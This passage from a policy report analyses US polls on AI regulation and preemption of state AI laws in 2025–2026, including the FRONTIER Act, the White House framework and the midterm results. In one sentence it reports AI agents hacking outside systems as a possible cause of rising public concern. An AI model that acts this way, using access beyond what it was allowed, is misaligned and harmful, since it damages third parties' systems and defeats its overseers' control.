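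### Replacing state laws or removing them

The polls so far suggest that voters would accept federal rules in place of state ones but reject a gap with no rules. The closest direct test only partly supports this. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that opposes preemption, surveyed 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 and asked about state authority both with and without a federal standard. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) gives these results:

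| Question | Would block state laws | Would allow state laws | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill to stop states from making AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| A single national standard, or a minimum that states may exceed | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Whether blocking states makes sense once Congress sets a standard | 31% | 56% | 14% |

Support for blocking state laws did not rise in the second and third rows, though it should have if the lack of federal rules were voters' main objection. In the second row, however, the alternative had also improved, because respondents could now have a federal minimum and stricter state laws together. Voters who prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws may still want states to be able to exceed it.

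The totals were steady, but support also shifted within the parties. Support for blocking state laws rose among Republicans from 41% in the first row to 46% in the second, and fell among Democrats from 30% to 24%. Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%. The offer of a federal rule may have won some of them over. But between the two questions, Demand Progress had described the policy as one that Republicans wanted and Democrats opposed, which could have moved voters toward their own party's position.

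Demand Progress's survey had opened with questions about trust in AI developers and the influence of large technology companies. On the trust question, 70% distrusted developers to give safety enough priority and 12% trusted them. Its respondents were therefore thinking about Big Tech before they chose, while TechNet's were thinking about China. Fewer people answered the later questions, with 1,529 responses for the second row and 1,468 for the third.

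Demand Progress' publicity is less reliable than its poll figures. *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet, a New Poll Finds* reports that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. But the pollster asked that question only of people who had called themselves Democrats, so the 79% cannot represent independents in general.

Later polls have described federal legislation only as a loss of protection. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes a bill to limit state laws on AI development, polled the districts of the bill's two sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), 56% in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed efforts to weaken state laws on catastrophic AI risks. The bill's supporters and opponents disagree about whether it would weaken protection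 overall, so these answers cannot show what voters would think of trading state laws for federal ones.

A randomized experiment could settle much of this by asking some voters about replacing state laws and others about removing them, but no pollster appears to have published one. The closest is in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies and randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Republican candidates who supported limits on state AI laws lost support in strongly Republican states but not elsewhere. However, the experiment did not vary what would replace the state laws.

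TechNet ran a smaller wording test in its November survey. About half the sample saw a statement that "individual states" should not control AI development for the whole country, and 17% of them disagreed. The other half saw one about "large states like California or Texas", and 23% disagreed. Neither statement described the federal alternative.

A proper test would randomly assign each respondent to one of four proposals. Three would block state AI laws for ten years, with either no federal rules, weaker ones or equally strict ones in their place. The fourth would set an equally strict federal minimum and let states go further, to test whether support depends on states keeping that power. Every version would name the same kinds of law, offer "not sure" as an answer and come before any arguments about China or technology companies.

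With 1,000 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two results near 50% would be about 4.4 points for simple random samples, and nearer six after typical weighting. That would be precise enough to detect an effect half the size of the one AIPI found for data centers. If opposition fell sharply only when the federal rules were equally strict, voters would mainly want to keep the safeguards. If opposition stayed high under equally strict federal rules and fell only when states could go further, voters would also want states to keep their power to act.

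## Whether federal AI policy departs from what the public wants

In 2025 the main federal proposals would have stopped states from regulating AI and replaced their laws with little or nothing. In 2026 lawmakers began to pair preemption with duties on AI companies, so the comparison with public opinion differs between proposals. By early December Congress had enacted none of them.

### The federal proposals of 2026

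In March, the White House published the legislative recommendation that Trump's December order had called for. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and decide where data centers go. But they could not regulate AI development, or penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. The framework is nonbinding, and *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes it as a list of recommendations with no directives for federal agencies.

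The framework proposes some federal rules in return. AI services that minors are likely to use would need age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm. For the most advanced models, it calls only for national security agencies to understand them and plan how to address any concerns, and it recommends against any new federal body to write AI rules. Its approach to AI development therefore resembles the 2025 moratorium without the ten-year limit.

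In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable ones). Days later Obernolte and Trahan, who had clashed over the moratorium a year before, released a joint draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use the models. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

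The draft would have replaced some state rules and removed others. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal versions. California also requires developers of every size to post summaries of their training data, but the draft would have kept transparency reporting only for frontier developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). It would also have replaced part of California's watermarking mandate with voluntary standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft turned a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

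On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which requires risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. It also sets a "uniform national standard" for catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Its preemption of state law is narrower than in the June version. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

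The preemption also became permanent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the preemption taking effect immediately, while the market of private auditors would take years to set up. Even some of the bill's admirers wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Half of the likely voters AIPI polled would let states regulate only "until Congress passes federal legislation". The FRONTIER Act would formally meet that condition when it passed, before the federal replacements were ready.

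Senate negotiators were working on something stronger by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Ted Cruz was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could judge how much state law the bill would override.

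Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On November 19 Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined a bill with mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

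### The case that policy defies the public

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is running to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants the public to control the future of AI instead of "a small handful of tech leaders" (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Public Citizen accuses the federal government of repeatedly failing to pass meaningful AI protections in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

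The polls do show that a large majority wants more from government. In early 2026, 65% told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough, up from 69% a year earlier, but respondents could not answer that it was doing too much. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, let respondents choose either more or less regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more in October and 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

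It is less clear that the White House departs from public opinion by opposing a new regulator. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), but the appealing word "bipartisan" may have raised that figure. When Navigator let people pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 33% picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts. People can want an agency without trusting it more than the alternatives, so the two results are compatible, but the Navigator result makes support for an agency look less firm.

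### The case that policy serves other public wishes

Supporters of the administration's approach can also cite public opinion, since Gallup found in 2025 that most Americans want the country to lead in AI. The White House argues that a patchwork of state rules would hurt American competitiveness, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

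But 79% of Gallup's respondents called American leadership important, and 80% would keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development. Those shares add up to 159%, so at least 59% of respondents held both views. In May 2026, a Fox News poll offered a similar choice to 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Protecting the public came first for 80% and promoting innovation for 19% (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Republicans chose protection almost as often as Democrats, 77% to 83%.

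The same voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries, so wanting the country to lead does not necessarily mean wanting it to act alone. About six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently.

The argument for a national standard has better support. In the Fox News poll, 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and 39% said the same of state governments. Respondents could give both answers, so the result doesn't show that they want to exclude the states. The technology industry came first, at 54%, which may mean that voters want companies to make the rules or that they want to hold companies responsible for harm. The Fox News results and the preference for federal leadership that Annenberg and Politico found suggest that the public shares the president's wish for a national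 standard, though he departs from public opinion in wanting that standard to be "minimally burdensome".

### How much voters care

These majorities may not matter much to politicians. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers are close to random, because people oblige the interviewer with opinions on questions they have hardly considered. Even if the opinions are real, a politician could expect nobody to vote based on them. Senior congressional staff seemed to expect this in the spring. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of those surveyed thought AI or data centers would be among the three issues most important to midterm voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

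Americans seem fairly settled on wanting more AI regulation, but less sure how to do it. Majorities favor more regulation in poll after poll, under different wordings and in both parties, which would not happen if people were answering at random. Support for a particular policy, though, can move by nearly twenty points depending on the alternative offered, as it did in AIPI's data center questions. Americans also admit to gaps in their knowledge of AI. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading its development represented their interests, 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% said they didn't know enough to say.

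How much they care depends heavily on how a pollster asks:

| Survey in 2026 | What respondents did | Result for AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Rated how urgent it is for the government to address AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent | No other issue in the question |
| Echelon Insights, June | Picked the country's biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16 | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
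| Pew Research Center, July | Named one issue for local candidates to discuss, with no list | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| Navigator Research, October | Picked five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% | Inflation and the cost of living, 61% |

The Fox News question let respondents call AI urgent without ranking it above anything else, but the other three required them to choose among issues. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 1% put AI first. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to name an issue in their own words, AI fell below the 4% needed to appear in the published results. A member of Congress who read these figures in July could reasonably have concluded that few votes depended on AI.

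By October that conclusion was less certain. The share of Navigator's respondents who picked AI as one of five priorities had risen from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, level with crime and taxes. No other issue Navigator tested grew as much that year. The rise came as AI agents hacked outside systems and, in September, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about their companies' products. Navigator did not test whether those events caused the rise, and interest that follows alarming news may fade. People who pick AI as one of five priorities also would not necessarily change their vote over it.

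### What the midterms can tell

The main survey of people who voted in November, the AP Voter Poll, points to other causes for the Republican defeat. Associated Press' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (2026) attributes the losses to rising prices. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which draws on the same fifty-state survey, adds that most voters seemed exhausted by Trump himself.

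AI still affected some races. In August, Levy (2026) described growing local opposition to data centers in *All the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that this anger helped Democrats in key races, and that super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. But someone who votes against a data center may be concerned about electricity bills or noise and have no view on audits of frontier models or on preemption.

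A much larger claim, that 56% of voters cited AI in their vote, also circulated after the election. EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), a post by a privacy advocacy group, repeats the figure from another site's headline and gives no question wording, sample or pollster. Even if accurate, the figure would not show how many of these voters voted differently because of AI, or which policy they wanted.

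Clara Ence Morse, a reporter interviewed in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, said Republicans and Democrats had not yet taken distinct party positions on AI policy. A voter who wanted stricter rules therefore couldn't assume that a Democrat would support them and a Republican wouldn't. The election result changes who will write federal AI policy, but it isn't good evidence of what voters want that policy to be.

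### Which federal actions match the polls

"Federal policy" includes presidential actions, House and Senate votes, bills that never reached a vote, and the absence of a law. Some of these are closer to public opinion than others.

| Federal action | Does it agree with the measured majority? |
|---|---|
| House passes the ten-year moratorium, May 2025 | No. More people opposed such a block than supported it, including among Republicans. |
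| Senate strikes the moratorium, July 2025 | Yes. |
| White House order of December 2025 and framework of March 2026 | In part. Most people with a view prefer federal leadership, but most also want stronger rules. |
| White House order on voluntary model reviews, June 2026 | In part. It adds oversight, but voters favor mandatory standards. |
| FRONTIER Act and Senate draft, neither passed | Yes on duties for developers. On preventing stricter state laws, the polls conflict or don't ask. |
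| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline, not yet a bill | Yes, as far as the polls go. |
| No general federal law on AI safety by December 2026 | No. |

Congress has not passed a safety law, which leaves the majority without the regulation it wants. But it has not passed a preemption law either, so the states kept their powers, as most respondents preferred when pollsters asked about blocking state laws outright. States have used those powers, and Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, found lawmakers of both parties pressing ahead with regulation in June.

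The clearest conflict with public opinion is therefore that there is no federal safety law and the White House has resisted one. In September Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". The unpassed bills are evidence that some members of Congress were moving toward the public's position, but they protect nobody unless they become law.

### Why a gap would not prove industry control

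Technology companies lobby, donate and have much to gain from light regulation, so it is natural to suspect their influence when policy departs from the polls. The best-known evidence for this suspicion is Gilens and Page (2014). *Testing Theories of American Politics* compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the government did in the following four years. Average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy once the preferences of affluent Americans and organized interest groups were accounted for.

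Majorities often fail to get their way, whatever the subject. In the same data, the government adopted only around 43% of the changes that about 80% of the public favored. It would therefore be ordinary for the government not to pass an AI safety law that two thirds or three quarters of Americans want, and less than four years have passed since most of the AI polls. The comparison is loose because Gilens and Page used questions about particular changes, and "more regulation" is not one.

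Critics also doubt that the study shows rule by the rich. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the study's questions. When they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they preferred 53% of the time. Average citizens may often get what they want only because richer people want it too. But the wishes of the rich can explain a gap between AI policy and public opinion only if the rich want something different from the public.

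Legislative deadlock can explain much of the gap without any industry influence. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and lawmakers who agree that AI needs rules can still block one another because they disagree about what should happen to state laws. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission rejected the June draft on the day it came out. It also reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, rather than Obernolte, for AI legislation. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Johnson planned no House action before the election, despite several bipartisan proposals.

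Party loyalty is another obstacle. A Republican in Congress who agrees with the 61% of Republicans who want more regulation must still decide whether to break with Trump, and those voters may not punish a Republican who sides with him. The issue's low salience makes siding with Trump easier. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared state policies on 39 questions with public opinion in each state. It found that policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often on issues that got more public attention.

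AI companies want different things, which makes any control they have over policy harder to detect. In his post calling AI doom a hoax, Trump complained that the industry's leaders were asking for regulation that could bankrupt them, so he was resisting at least some of the companies on that point. He and TechNet agree on preemption, but that doesn't show who persuaded whom, and Trump may believe that regulation would make the country lose its lead.

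To show that the industry controls policy, researchers would need cases where the companies and the public wanted different things. The California rule on training data summaries could be one, if pollsters asked about it and lobbying records showed who sought its removal. Researchers could also check successive drafts of the FRONTIER Act to see whether provisions changed after meetings with companies or after complaints from safety groups. The sponsors say they took the safety groups' objections into account. Another option is to compare members of Congress from similar districts who received very different sums from the industry, although companies tend to give to members who already agree with them. Polls that broke down support for specific rules by income would test the argument about the affluent.

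The next Congress may provide some evidence of whether industry control of Congress explains federal AI policy. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised that comprehensive AI legislation will be a top priority from January, though Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Industry control will be a much better explanation if Democratic leaders quietly drop the rules that companies oppose and keep the preemption of state laws that companies want than if both chambers pass mandatory safety rules and Trump vetoes them.
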